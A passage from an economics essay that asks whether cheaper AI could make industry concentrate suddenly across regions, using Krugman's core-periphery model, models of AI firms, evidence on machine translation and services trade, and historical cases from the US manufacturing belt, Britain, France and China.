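If the gains are capped so that a town never becomes more than 2 points more attractive, no lead can outweigh a 3-point preference, and the towns share the industry. With a cap of 5 points, the outcome depends on the order in which the first few firms arrive. One town takes over if it gets four firms before its rival gets any, or five while the rival has only one. This happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, both towns soon have two firms, after which neither can become attractive enough to draw firms that prefer the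 other.

Arthur proved the general version. If the gains from clustering have no limit, one location dominates with probability one, and geography and chance events during entry determine which. One location may still dominate when those gains are limited, but locations may instead share the industry as they would if clustering brought no gains. Similarly, in the giant-firm model of Imas and colleagues, one firm takes a large market only when the gains from adding agents keep exceeding the costs.

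For most services, there is probably a limit to how much firms gain from having more suppliers nearby. A bookkeeping firm gains a lot from the first specialist software company nearby and little from the fiftieth. If so, AI could make several cities much bigger centres for bookkeeping without concentrating the whole business in one of them. Luck could still affect which cities grow, especially if the limit is high.

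Concentration also takes time in Arthur's process because, by construction, existing firms never move. Even a town that attracts every new firm gains share only as fast as firms enter.

### Many unequal places

Krugman made his regions identical to isolate the agglomeration forces. *Spatial Economics* (Redding 2024) reviews the quantitative spatial models that economists now use to study actual countries. These models represent hundreds or thousands of places that differ in natural advantages and in the cost of trading with one another. Many also include differences in people's tastes.

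A version without trade costs shows when such a model has one equilibrium. Let place *i* have natural advantages Aᵢ and population Lᵢ, and let the benefit of living there be

Aᵢ + a ln Lᵢ − β ln Lᵢ.

The middle term is the gain from having others nearby, and the last is the effect of tastes, rents or both. People move until this benefit, call it v, is the same everywhere, which gives

ln Lᵢ = (Aᵢ − v)/(β − a).

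If a is smaller than β, better places are larger and there is exactly one stable pattern for a given total population. If a is larger than β, a place becomes more attractive as it gains people, and where people gather can depend on history.

Redding reports that in the full models, economists can derive sufficient conditions for a single equilibrium that depend only on elasticities, the counterparts of a and β. The conditions hold for any network of trade costs, so if an economy meets them, no fall in trade costs can make its equilibrium jump, because the only equilibrium shifts a little with each small change.

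Gradual concentration can still be large. If one place's natural advantages are worth 5% more than another's, it has 65% more people when β − a is 0.1 and twelve times as many when β − a is 0.02. A technology that slightly strengthened agglomeration forces, and so lowered β − a, could therefore concentrate an economy heavily without crossing a threshold.

A sceptic can reply that some of these models rule out multiple equilibria by assumption. Researchers want definite predictions about the effects of a new motorway, and a model can give these only if it has a single equilibrium. Redding notes that modellers also tend to use immovable land, instead of Krugman's farmers, as the force that spreads activity out. Land makes the models more tractable, but the two forces respond quite differently to falling transport costs. Models that use land this way leave out the force whose weakening causes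 the sudden concentration in Krugman's model.

A close fit to the data does not settle the matter either, because researchers can always find values of the unobserved advantages Aᵢ that make a model of this kind reproduce today's cities exactly. If a town is large only because a factory happened to open there in 1890, the model may still attribute its size to a high Aᵢ.

Researchers looking for multiple equilibria have sometimes found many. *Equilibrium Multiplicity* (2024) estimates the equilibria of 2,220 simulated cities in which people care about who their neighbours are. In a selection of 15 cities, the number ranges from 1 to 127. It is highest in cities with many locations, strong social preferences and little difference in amenities. The study models neighbourhoods within a city, so its results are weak evidence about whole regions, but the pattern supports both sides of the argument.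 Strong differences between places can leave only one equilibrium, though strong attractions between people can still produce several.

Redding also describes Allen and Donaldson's estimates for the United States, which imply that small, temporary shocks can have permanent effects. In their account, the economy has several steady states, but only one path from any starting point. Its history therefore affects where it ends up, but a change in expectations alone cannot put it on a different path.

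The argument from uniqueness therefore depends on accurate estimates of a and β, and the existing estimates come from economies without much AI. If AI raised a or lowered β enough, an economy that now has one equilibrium could have several.

### How long a move takes

Even if the sceptic is right that the even split becomes unstable, the incentives to move are tiny just past that point. In Krugman's model, at a trade cost of T = 1.5, each percentage point that a region adds to its share of workers raises its real-wage advantage by only about 0.09%. If, for illustration, a 1% advantage moves 0.5% of all workers each year, a region that starts with 51% of workers would need about 37 years to reach 55%. At the trade cost where the incentive is strongest, about T = 1.27, it would still need about 20 years.

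Buildings and machines slow the adjustment further. In the dynamic models that Redding reviews, workers who leave a declining region make its capital less productive, so owners invest less. With less capital, the return to labour falls and more workers leave, so a single shock can keep affecting a region long after it occurs.

In *Technological Progress and Economic Geography*, Tabuchi, Thisse and Zhu (2014) centre their model on the cost of moving. They found that rising labour productivity concentrates activity whatever the level of transport costs, while falling transport costs do not affect location. Rising productivity has this effect because a fixed cost of moving matters less as incomes grow. A 5% pay advantage is worth 1,000 a year to someone who earns 20,000 and 2,000 to someone who earns 40,000. When workers differ in ability, the most productive move first and the others follow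 in order as productivity rises. AI that made human workers more productive everywhere could therefore concentrate activity gradually, even if it did not change the cost of serving distant customers.

Organisations may be slower to change than workers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities, which the paper expects to remain rapid. It gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had argued that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention where safety is critical.

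Their 2026 essay announces a research organisation and sets out its worldview, so it offers an argument but doesn't test it. It also doesn't discuss regions. Applied to bookkeeping, the argument would mean that a client has to change how it approves invoices, stores records and assigns responsibility for errors before it can replace its local bookkeeping firm. Thousands of clients would make these changes at different times, which would spread even a true jump over many years.

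Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will eliminate such bottlenecks. They attribute this belief to many chief executives of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics. They also think that people can and should remove some bottlenecks, such as by making drug testing more efficient. The more these reforms succeed, the less organisations will act as a brake.

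### Workers that firms can copy

The arguments from tastes and from moving costs both assume that production needs people who live nearby. AI workers need not migrate. A bookkeeping firm that wins clients in another region can rent ten thousand more copies of its AI system if enough computing is available. The copies need no housing and have no family ties to a place, so their β in the logit rule is zero.

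People's attachment to a region would then keep them there, but not its industry. This already happens in Krugman and Venables's linked-firm model, where nobody emigrates but the poorer country still suddenly loses its manufacturing. Varied tastes among workers cannot make that loss more gradual, but differences among firms could, if some had reasons to stay that others lacked.

Once firms can copy their workers, the pace of concentration would depend on customers and the supply of computing. Some clients will pay extra for an accountant they have known for twenty years, and others will leave when their contract ends. A logit rule can also describe these clients' choices, where λ is the distant firm's share of sales and β is the spread of clients' loyalties. If that spread is small, a region could lose most of its bookkeeping business within a few contract cycles, while most of its bookkeepers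 still lived there.

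## Which costs AI lowers and which would tip an economy

Cheaper machine cognition can tip an economy only if it changes something that the economy's tipping point depends on. AI most obviously lowers the cost of doing the work, but in Krugman's model that cost doesn't affect where industry settles.

### Work that gets cheaper everywhere

The formulas for the break point and the sustain point contain only σ, μ and T. As Krugman notes, choosing suitable units eliminates every other parameter, including the labour that firms need.

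Suppose a manufacturer needs F workers to start production and c workers for each unit. Free entry leaves each firm with σF workers and an output of F(σ − 1)/c. If AI halves c in both regions, every firm makes twice as much with the same workforce and charges half the price. If AI halves F, there are twice as many firms, each half the size, and consumers get more varieties. Either way, real wages rise by the same proportion in both regions. Migration depends only on the ratio of real wages between the regions, so nobody moves.

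This result depends partly on how people spend. In the model, manufactures take a fixed share μ of spending, but real households may change that share when prices fall. Suppose services take 40% of spending and their price halves. If a 1% fall in their relative price raises the relative quantity bought by 1.5%, their share rises to about 49%. If it raises the quantity by only 0.5%, their share falls to 32%. Cheaper cognition could therefore raise or lower μ.

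Krugman also assumes that shipping uses up a fixed fraction of the goods, so a product that is cheaper to make is also cheaper to ship. Services may not work that way. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 100 preparing a client's accounts, and another 70 on calls, travel and unfamiliar rules if the client is in the other region. T is then 170/100, or 1.7.

| What AI does | Cost of the accounts | Extra cost of distance | T |
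|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 1.70 |
| Halves both costs | 50 | 35 | 1.70 |
| Halves only the cost of the accounts | 50 | 70 | 2.40 |
| Halves only the cost of distance | 100 | 35 | 1.35 |

With the textbook values, the break point is 1.63, so only the values in the last row tip the economy. The outcome depends on whether AI lowers the cost of producing accounts or the cost of distance faster. If AI makes accounts cheaper but doesn't lower the cost of distance, distance matters more than before, so bookkeepers have more reason to stay near their clients.

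Uniform savings can still concentrate activity gradually. In the model by Tabuchi, Thisse and Zhu, this happens because higher incomes make a fixed cost of moving less important.

### The price of renting AI

The price of renting a copy of the AI, r, also does not appear in the coordination threshold in the model by Imas and colleagues. A change in r changes the costs of large and small AI firms by the same percentage, so it gives neither an advantage. Their proof uses r only in the assumption that a very small AI-only firm could cover its costs.

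However, r does determine when AI-only firms undercut human-only ones. That happens once

r / (output per copy) < required pay / (output per person),

with each type of firm at its best size. In the earlier example of sudden job loss, human teams produce 13.8 units per member, people require pay of 1, and the AI has task skills of 4. The table applies the model's formula to that example.

| AI coordination | Best size of an AI firm | AI firms undercut human firms when a copy costs less than |
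|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.33 |

Toby Ord's estimate for present-day agents, 0.48 to 0.68, includes the value in the first row. At that level, AI firms would replace human firms when the price of a copy fell from 1 to about 0.54, even if coordination did not improve. Prices would halve in about three months at Epoch AI's rate and in about 16 months at Zhu's. But each new firm would have two or three copies, so employment would collapse without any firm-level concentration.

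There is some evidence of undercutting. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which both jobs and earnings on online freelance platforms fell after generative AI arrived, while the remaining work became more complex. Freelancers mostly work alone, so they have no coordination advantage to protect them.

In a finite market, the price of a copy, r, can also affect when a giant firm appears. Suppose an AI has a poor task skill of 1 but a coordination ability of 1.1, and the market has room for a thousand copies. One firm running all of them would produce about 11.5 units per copy, which is less than the human teams produce, so it could undercut them only if r fell below about 0.83. A fall in price could then bring in a giant firm suddenly, but only because coordination had already passed the threshold.

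### Serving customers at a distance

AI has lowered a trade cost at least once, on the online marketplace eBay. In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own machine-learning system for translating item titles, starting with English and Spanish. MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports that human experts accepted 90% of the new Spanish titles, up from 82%.

Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, treated eBay's new machine translation system as a natural experiment. They compared sales records from before and after its introduction and found that it raised exports by 10.9% between countries whose users could use it. Brynjolfsson compared the effect to making the world 26% smaller. Trade also rose by 1.06% for each extra word in an item's title, which fits with translation being the cause, since longer titles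 are harder to understand without it.

Domestic buyers rarely need a translation, so the system lowered the cost of distance without making the goods cheaper. In Krugman's model, exports relative to home sales are proportional to T^(1−σ). With σ = 5, a 10.9% rise in that ratio corresponds to a fall in T of about 2.6%. An economy at T = 1.75 would need three such falls to pass the break point at 1.63. The study measured trade but not whether any sellers moved. Brynjolfsson also warned against generalising from it, because eBay had to change very little else to benefit and most companies would have to change much more.

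*The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* gives a much larger estimate, using data from 2015 to 2020 on 35,575 popular mobile apps, each linked to its developer's AI patents. On average, AI raised an app's number of foreign users more than tenfold. But a better app presumably attracts users at home too, so this is weak evidence that distance matters less. The effect on foreign users was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on cross-border data flows, which suggests that governments can keep T high.

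Language models may have made it easier for people to sell services in a second language. Wong (2025), in *Levelling the playing field*, summarises a working paper by Cao and Li on Upwork, a freelancing platform that operates mainly in English. Cao and Li compared native and non-native English speakers over the 11 months before and the 11 months after ChatGPT's release. Work declined for both groups, but non-native speakers' total earnings improved by 5.5% relative to native speakers', and non-native speakers gained more clients in rich countries.

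Cao and Li then repeated the test with a pretend release date one year earlier, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Non-native speakers still gained 3.2%. Subtracting that trend leaves a gain of about 2.3%, and the same correction removes almost all of the effect on the number of jobs.

Forecast effects are larger. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* simulates several scenarios in which AI raises global trade by 34% to 37% by 2040. Part of that increase comes from higher productivity and new trade in AI services, but even if all of it came from lower trade costs, T would fall by only 7% to 8% with σ = 5.

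AI makes it easier to serve an American client from Bangalore, but it can also do the work that the client used to send there. So far, offshored work is still growing. *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (未尽研究, 2026) reports central bank figures showing that India's software services exports rose 8.2% in the 2025/26 financial year, to $221.4 billion. IT services grew 12% and engineering 11%, while the outsourcing of routine business processes hardly grew. India's exports of digitally delivered services have risen 45% since 2022, against 32% worldwide, according to figures from the bank ING reported in IT之家's *研究显示：印度外包行业几乎没被AI挤占市场* (2026).

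The Philippines has a similar industry, with about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025. It is still adding jobs, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to replace some of these workers' tasks.

These figures are consistent with a falling T, but they don't show that AI caused the fall, since both industries were growing long before language models. They are evidence against the idea that AI has already brought most offshored work home, though the slow growth in routine work may be an early sign of that shift.

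### A larger footloose sector

AI could also free services that now have to be near their customers, which would raise μ, the share of spending that goes to footloose industries. When μ rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and σ stays at 5, the break-point formula gives

T⁴ = (1.3 × 1.5) / (0.3 × 0.5) = 13,

so the break point rises from about 1.63 to 1.90. An economy at T = 1.75 would go from a stable even split to an unstable one, although the trade cost had not changed.

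The even split becomes unstable when μ rises above about 0.45. If μ then fell, industry would stay concentrated until μ dropped below about 0.39. A law requiring local offices for some of the newly freed services might therefore fail to bring back the industries that had left.

A 0.1 rise in μ is large, because a tenth of all spending would have to move from tied to footloose industries. Services trade has shifted in that direction. *Global Services Trade Is Shifting Decisively Toward Digital Delivery* (2026), a report by the consultancy Andaman Partners, puts the digitally delivered share of services trade at 55% in 2025, up from about 43% in 2015. But the share was over 60% in 2020, during the pandemic and before ChatGPT existed. These figures also cover only services trade, while μ is a share of all spending.

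The best evidence on AI and work that can be done anywhere concerns the effect of remote work on AI adoption, rather than the reverse. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) estimates that if a firm's share of remote jobs is 10 percentage points higher, the share of its job advertisements asking for generative-AI skills rises by about 0.4 points. Across occupations within a firm, the effect is about 0.7 points. Firms seem to adopt AI first in work that is already remote. That could make such work more productive, but it doesn't show that AI is making more work remote.

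A rise in μ might also have a smaller effect than usual if AI replaces the workers whose local spending sustains a cluster. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on regional economies, local service firms choose between keeping their specialists and renting AI from an outside supplier. When a law office replaces its staff, the wages they would have spent at local businesses go to the supplier as fees. If the office's owners live elsewhere, the money it saves also leaves the region.

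This leakage can cause a sudden change. A firm must pay salaries whether business is good or bad, but it pays for AI only as it uses it. As some firms automate, local demand weakens, and a fixed payroll becomes riskier for the rest. Better AI can then tip a whole region into automation, even though every firm would earn more if they all kept their staff and used AI to assist those workers. So a technology that improves equally everywhere could still suddenly damage every region that rents it from outside. This is plausible for a town whose firms sell services mainly to local customers, but the effect would be weaker in a town with customers all over the country.

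### Products that become more alike

If AI gives every bookkeeper the same skills and the same style, clients will switch more readily when one becomes cheaper. In the model, this raises σ and works against concentration. With μ = 0.4, raising σ from 5 to 6 gives

T⁵ = (1.233 × 1.4) / (0.433 × 0.6) ≈ 6.64,

which lowers the break point to about 1.46. When products are close substitutes, people lose little by living far from most of the varieties, and firms have weaker economies of scale. The sustain point also falls, from 1.81 to about 1.57. At T = 1.6, this change could even break up an existing core.

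AI might instead make products more varied, for example by letting a small firm tailor its service to each client. With σ = 4, the break point rises to about 1.97.

Nobody has measured the effect of AI on σ directly. The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which novices gained far more than experienced agents, suggests that AI makes workers more alike. But workers can be equally skilled and still offer different things. Data on markups hint that AI lowers σ. Closer substitutes would lower markups, but Firooz, Leduc and Liu associate growth in AI job advertisements with a 5% rise in markups, which would correspond to a fall in σ from 5 to about 4.2. If firms are just keeping part of their cost savings, however, the rise has nothing to do with how similar their products are.

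### Unequal access to the best models

So far, both regions have had the same AI. If one has better AI, its firms have lower production costs. These costs no longer cancel out when migrants compare the regions, so the even split is no longer an equilibrium.

How much a productivity gap between regions matters depends on the trade cost. Suppose better AI lets firms in region 1 make each unit with 1% less labour than firms in region 2. In a numerical solution with σ = 5 and μ = 0.4, region 1 ends up with about 52% of manufacturing at T = 2, but all of it at T = 1.7. At the lower trade cost, region 1's share rises smoothly to about two thirds as its advantage grows from zero to roughly 0.9%. Once the advantage passes that point, the remaining manufacturing moves there too.

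If region 2 later gets the same AI, the industry still doesn't come back, because 1.7 is below the sustain point. A lead of a few years could therefore have a permanent effect. The calculation leaves out rents and people's attachment to places, either of which could easily outweigh a 1% advantage.

The gaps between countries may be much larger than 1%. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, project that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Over ten years, the country at the top would gain nearly 9% on the one at the bottom. In their model, countries that adopt AI slowly still benefit because they can import cheaper goods and services from the leaders, but they lose competitiveness in the industries that AI affects most. Filippucci and colleagues also find that slow adopters could catch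 up partly by learning from their trading partners.

Language is one reason AI use differs between countries. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), researchers at Microsoft studied countries whose languages have little text for training AI. Use per person there is less than half that of other countries. After adjusting for income and other differences, the researchers estimate that language lowers the share of people who use AI by about 20%. Better multilingual models could close that 20% gap.

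Unequal use of AI differs from unequal access to it. A firm that has ignored a model on public sale can start renting it tomorrow, unless the supplier refuses to serve it. There is much less evidence on who cannot get the best models, and what they lose as a result, than on who uses AI. *AI as a Service* (2026), a policy paper on East and Southeast Asian economies, accepts that they will depend on foreign providers and recommends keeping that dependence diversified and reversible. If Krugman's model is even roughly right, an industry that left in the meantime might not return even if the dependence were reversed.

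Better AI in one region may not favour that region. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamas (2025) model an advanced economy that has all the computing and exports problem-solving services, and an emerging economy that does routine work. If AI can do only routine work, it frees the emerging economy's most knowledgeable people to solve problems, and the advanced economy's net exports of these services fall. Those net exports rise if AI can solve difficult problems itself. The old division of labour can therefore narrow at first and then deepen as AI improves, even though the advanced economy has all the computing throughout.

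### The channels compared

In the table, "towards a jump" means that a change brings an evenly split economy or industry closer to its tipping point.

| What AI changes | Quantity in the model | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper production everywhere | F and c, the labour firms need | None, if spending shares and T stay the same | Proved within Krugman's model |
| Cheaper AI copies | r | Leaves the coordination threshold unchanged, but can suddenly replace human firms | Proved within the model; falling freelance work fits it |
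| Better teamwork among AI agents | y | Towards a jump to giant firms | Estimates of present ability are well below 1 |
| Cheaper service at a distance | T falls | Towards a jump at first; away from one when T is close to 1, if rents or wages matter | Strong for eBay in 2014; suggestive for recent services trade |
| More footloose services | μ rises | Towards a jump | Weak; firms adopt AI where work is already remote |
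| Wages replaced by fees to outside suppliers | Local spending falls | Weakens clusters, but can tip a region into automation | Theory only |
| More similar products | σ rises | Away from a jump | Indirect and conflicting |
| Better AI in some places than others | Regions no longer identical | Usually towards the better-equipped region, gradually and then possibly in a jump | Good on unequal use, poor on unequal access |

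## What happened to industry when transport costs fell

Krugman designed his model to explain why factories concentrated in a few regions during the railway age, so that period should be its easiest test. Tabuchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economic historian Paul Bairoch that the real price of transport fell about tenfold between 1800 and 1910. If trade costs passed a break point during this fall, industry should have stayed where it was for a long time and then gathered in a core region.

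### The American manufacturing belt

Krugman's main historical example was the US manufacturing belt. *Making Sense of the Manufacturing Belt* (Crafts and Klein, 2010) places its corners at Green Bay, St Louis, Baltimore and Portland, Maine. In 1900 the belt had a sixth of the country's land and a little over half of its people, but about four fifths of its manufacturing output.

Klein (2023), in *From the Manufacturing Belt to the Rust Belt*, summarises Krugman's account in one condition. A firm serves the whole country from a single plant in the belt as long as

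s × x × t < F,

where x is the number of units it sells, s is the share of customers outside the belt, t is the cost of shipping a unit to them, and F is the fixed cost of a second plant. Suppose a stove maker sells 100,000 stoves a year, 40% of them outside the belt, and a second plant would cost $80,000 a year. If freight is $3 a stove, shipping costs $120,000 and the second plant pays for itself. At $1 a stove, shipping costs $40,000 and one plant is enough.

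Between 1833 and 1900, the average cost of moving a ton one mile by rail fell from 6.2 cents to 0.73 cents, while new production methods favoured bigger factories. Both changes made it easier to supply the country from one region. The stove maker's threshold is $2 a stove, but a maker of pianos or ploughs would have a different one. The condition therefore explains why factories gathered in the belt without implying that they all did so at once.

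Kim's *Expansion of Markets and the Geographic Distribution of Economic Activities* (1995) provides the best-known figures. He found that regional specialisation, or how much regions differ in their industries, rose substantially from 1860 to about 1900, levelled off between the world wars, and fell continuously from the 1930s to 1987, when his data end. That resembles the bell-shaped path. However, regions can specialise without forming a core and a periphery. If one region makes all the tyres and another makes all the cloth, they are highly specialised even though both have factories.

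Kim also measured how unevenly each industry was spread across regions, on a scale where 0 means no more unevenly than manufacturing as a whole. The average rose from about 0.24 in the late nineteenth century to 0.316 in 1927, then fell to 0.197 in 1987.

Crafts and Klein (2021), in *Spatial Concentration of Manufacturing Industries in the United States*, dispute the rise in concentration. They use an index that corrects for plant size, because an industry with very few plants looks concentrated even if its owners chose the sites at random. They also count jobs in neighbouring states as partly clustered together. Suppose twelve equal firms occupy four squares of a sixteen-square grid, three in each. An index that ignores neighbours gives a score of 0.127 whether or not the four squares touch. The index that counts neighbours gives 0.286 if they touch and 0.065 if they don't.

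| Year | Belt's share of US manufacturing jobs | Average industry, ignoring neighbours | Average industry, counting neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 87.2% | 0.104 | 0.223 |
| 1900 | 80.3% | 0.096 | 0.207 |
| 1910 | 78.3% | 0.123 | 0.206 |
| 1940 | 73.6% | 0.118 | 0.183 |
| 1967 | 61.7% | 0.079 | 0.122 |
| 1987 | 48.8% | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2007 | 42.9% | 0.056 | 0.098 |

Between 1900 and 1910, the index that ignores neighbouring states rose by 28%, which could look like the start of a jump in concentration. The index that accounts for neighbouring states hardly changed. Many industries were spreading from the Northeast to the Midwest, into states that did not border one another. By 1920, for example, most jobs in electric lighting were in New York, Ohio and Illinois. Neither index is simply right, because an industry that gathers in three separate states has still left most of the others.

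The belt's share of jobs is closest to what Krugman's model predicts, and it shows no jump in either direction. It fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1880 to 1940 and by about 0.5 points a year from then until 2007. Even in the fastest stretch, from 1947 to 1958, it lost less than one point a year. (Klein's review puts the 1880 share at 84.3%, which would make the early decline a little gentler.)

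Crafts and Klein cite an older calculation by the economist Richard Easterlin that also suggests a steady pace. At least 30% of manufacturing workers in 1947 would have had to move to another state to restore the 1869 distribution. About 8 percentage points of that shift occurred between 1889 and 1909, 11 between 1909 and 1929, and 5 between 1929 and 1947.

None of this rules out a jump before 1880. Krugman thought the belt emerged with the railways and was in place by the 1860s. By 1891 the railways had cut transport costs to about a tenth of their level in the 1820s, so most of that fall came before the table begins. Kim's series starts in 1860, which is still too late to show how the belt formed.

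### How the belt formed and what held it together

In historians' accounts, the regions differed from the start. According to Klein, early European settlement, natural resources and canals all influenced where the manufacturing belt began. The geographer David Meyer argued that it grew out of separate industrial systems on the East Coast and in the Midwest. Between about 1850 and 1880, eastern firms had to ship complex goods such as reapers 300 to 1,000 miles to midwestern farmers, and both shipping and marketing at that distance were expensive. This gave midwestern firms the chance to build large factories. By the time railways had joined the two markets, the midwestern firms could compete, and both regions kept their industry.

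If Meyer is right, trade costs between two industrial regions fell far without either region losing its factories to the other, though the East kept its lead in cheap standard goods such as textiles, which wholesalers could ship in bulk. This outcome is closer to the version of the model in which each region keeps some industries than to the one in which a region loses them all.

In their 2010 paper, Crafts and Klein test what kept factories in the belt once it existed. They calculate each state's market potential by dividing the income of every market, including foreign ones, by its distance from the state, then adding up the results. A market with an income of 100 adds 1 if it is 100 km away and 0.1 if it is 1,000 km away. They then examine where 19 industries were located in each census from 1880 to 1920.

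Industries with large plants tended to locate in states with high market potential, as the model predicts. So did industries that sold mostly to other manufacturers and, from 1890, those that bought a lot from them. Farm inputs affected location until about 1900, while coal and educated workers seldom made a measurable difference. By 1920 the links between manufacturers affected location more than any other factor in the study.

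Detroit is a good example of those links. Its firms already made boat engines, carriages and wheels when the car industry began, and in 1903 parts bought from other firms accounted for 95% of the cost of a Ford. A car maker based elsewhere would have had to ship in most of its parts.

Crafts and Klein estimate the effect of location on manufacturing by comparing states with economies of similar size. Rhode Island had about five times the market potential of Washington state. If Washington had been where Rhode Island was, its predicted share of manufacturing jobs in 1900 would have been 56% higher. California's would have been 30% higher in New Jersey's position. These effects are large, but far from enough to give well-located states all of the manufacturing and the others none.

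The method also forces these effects to be smooth. The equation allows market potential to matter more for some industries than for others, but it cannot represent a critical level at which industry suddenly moves. Crafts and Klein do not try to explain how the belt emerged, and they leave multiple equilibria for later work. Their results are therefore good evidence for the agglomeration forces in Krugman's model, but they provide almost no evidence about whether industry moved suddenly.

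Kim (1999), in *Regions, Resources, and Economic Geography*, gives more weight to natural advantages. He found that a consistent set of factor endowments, such as labour, capital and raw materials, explained much of where manufacturing was located between 1880 and 1987, though he did not rule out increasing returns. Crafts and Klein object that Kim left market potential out of his tests, and that labour and capital can move to the factories. The second objection is more serious, since a region may have many workers because it has many factories.

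### Why the belt lost its lead

The belt's share of jobs was already falling while American factories were still growing. The average plant had 11 workers in 1880 and 61 in 1947. Bigger plants should favour concentration, but the population was also moving west, which raised s in Krugman's condition. By the 1920s and 1930s, California had enough customers to support large car and tyre factories. In 1949, railways carried ten times as many cars within California as from Michigan to California.

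The belt's decline after 1940 fits the falling side of the bell-shaped path quite well. Average manufacturing pay in the core of the belt was 22% higher than in nearby southern states in 1890, 52% higher in 1940, and 15% higher in 1987. Moving a ton of freight one mile cost 18.5 cents in 1890, 5.6 cents in 1967 and 2.3 cents in 2000, all in 2001 prices. As shipping became cheaper, fewer firms had reason to pay the belt's high wages.

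Transport was only one cause of the region's decline. Klein describes a model by Simeon Alder and colleagues that attributes about 59% of the decline to labour conflict, because firms that faced strong unions paid more and invested less. The two explanations are compatible, since strong unions can raise wages in a region and cheap freight makes it possible for firms to leave.

Industry also remained unevenly spread as it dispersed. Car making moved south into a corridor from Michigan to Alabama, and parts suppliers followed the assembly plants. In 2007 the average American industry still scored 0.098 on the index that counts neighbours, almost twice the level economists conventionally call highly concentrated.

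### Britain's coalfields

Transport costs fell just as sharply in Britain. Its railways grew from 1,857 miles in 1840 to 21,855 miles in 1900. By 1865, sending goods by rail cost about a tenth of what sending them by road had cost in 1800, after adjusting for inflation.

Crafts and Mulatu (2006), in *How did the location of industry respond to falling transport costs*, found that the location of industry in Britain was quite persistent as transport costs fell before the First World War, and that regional specialisation changed little. Being close to customers attracted industries with large plants, but natural resources, especially coal, mattered much more. Their *What explains the location of industry in Britain, 1871-1931?*, which covers a longer period, also found that resources were the main influence and that economies of scale played a smaller part.

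An industry that uses a lot of coal may stay near the mines even when freight becomes much cheaper. Suppose it takes three tons of coal to make one ton of iron. If an ironworks moves 100 miles from the mine towards its customers, then for each ton of iron it saves the cost of shipping one ton that distance and adds the cost of shipping three. Cutting freight rates by 90% reduces both amounts, but the mine is still the cheaper site. The ironworks will move only when lower rents, lower wages or some other advantage outweighs the remaining difference. Krugman's model omits this effect because its manufacturers use only labour.

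Britain is weaker evidence against a threshold than it first appears. Much of the fall in transport costs came before 1871, and industry may already have gathered in its core by then. If so, the model would predict the stability that Crafts and Mulatu found, because a core persists while trade costs fall through the middle range. Britain is also so small that most of its factories were within a few hundred miles of most British customers, so market access differed less between regions than it did in the United States.

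### France at five dates

France comes closest to following the whole bell-shaped path. Combes, Lafourcade and colleagues (2011), in *The rise and fall of spatial inequalities in France*, compiled figures on output, jobs and population for every département, the main French administrative district, in 1860, 1896, 1930, 1982 and 2000. Manufacturing and services both became more concentrated and then less concentrated, while output per worker became more equal across the country.

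The result for services is especially relevant to AI because most arguments that concentration could jump again are about services, not factories. It shows that services can concentrate and then disperse, but it doesn't show that cheaper communication caused either change.

The paper also found sizeable gains from clustering throughout the period. Market potential had the most influence on where those gains were largest until 1930, and higher education did after that. If economic activity now depends more on where graduates are than on where customers are, a fall in the cost of reaching customers may matter less than it did in 1900.

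The figures cover only five dates, with gaps of 36, 34, 52 and 18 years, so they cannot show whether the rise was sudden. The figures for 1860 and 1896 would be the same whether a region lost most of its factories in the first fifteen years or a few each year throughout. Even an accurate bell shape would not show which happened, since some models produce it through a jump and others through smooth change.

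### China's trunk highways

All three histories lack a comparison group, so nobody knows, for example, how American industry would have moved without railways. The economist Benjamin Faber found a better comparison in China, which built about 35,000 km of trunk highways between 1992 and 2007. The planners wanted to connect provincial capitals and cities with more than half a million people, but the roads also connected many small counties that happened to lie between them.

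A simple comparison of connected and unconnected counties could still mislead, because planners may have routed the highways towards places they expected to grow. In a 2014 paper, Faber therefore predicted the routes from geography. He estimated how expensive building on each piece of land would be, given its slopes, water and other features, and calculated the cheapest network that would join all the target cities. A county on a predicted route was more likely to get a highway for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Faber estimated the effect of highways using only the variation in connections that these routes predicted.

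The small counties that gained a connection grew more slowly than those that did not, mainly because their industrial output grew more slowly. Krugman's model predicts an effect in this direction when a small market becomes easier to supply from a large one. The finding also contradicts the common hope that a new road will bring industry to a poor district.

However, the result doesn't show a threshold. The counties were much smaller than the cities from the start, and in a model with unequal regions, the larger one can gain industry smoothly as trade costs fall. A county can also grow more slowly without losing an industry. Finally, the estimate is an average. An average loss of 10%, for example, would suggest a jump if one county in ten lost all its industry and the rest lost none, but not if every county lost a tenth.

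To find a threshold, a researcher would need to know how much each county's trade costs fell. If one exists, the effect should be almost zero in counties with small reductions and very large in counties where the reduction passed the threshold.

### Why a threshold is hard to see

Historians usually know what it cost to move a ton one mile, but T in the model depends on the freight cost relative to the value of the goods. The table shows how the same tenfold fall in freight costs changes T for three products with invented starting costs, and compares the results with the textbook break point of 1.63.

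| Product | Freight as a share of factory price | T before | T after | Passes 1.63? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 800%, then 80% | 9.00 | 1.80 | No, still above it |
| Stoves | 100%, then 10% | 2.00 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Watches | 5%, then 0.5% | 1.05 | 1.005 | No, already below it |

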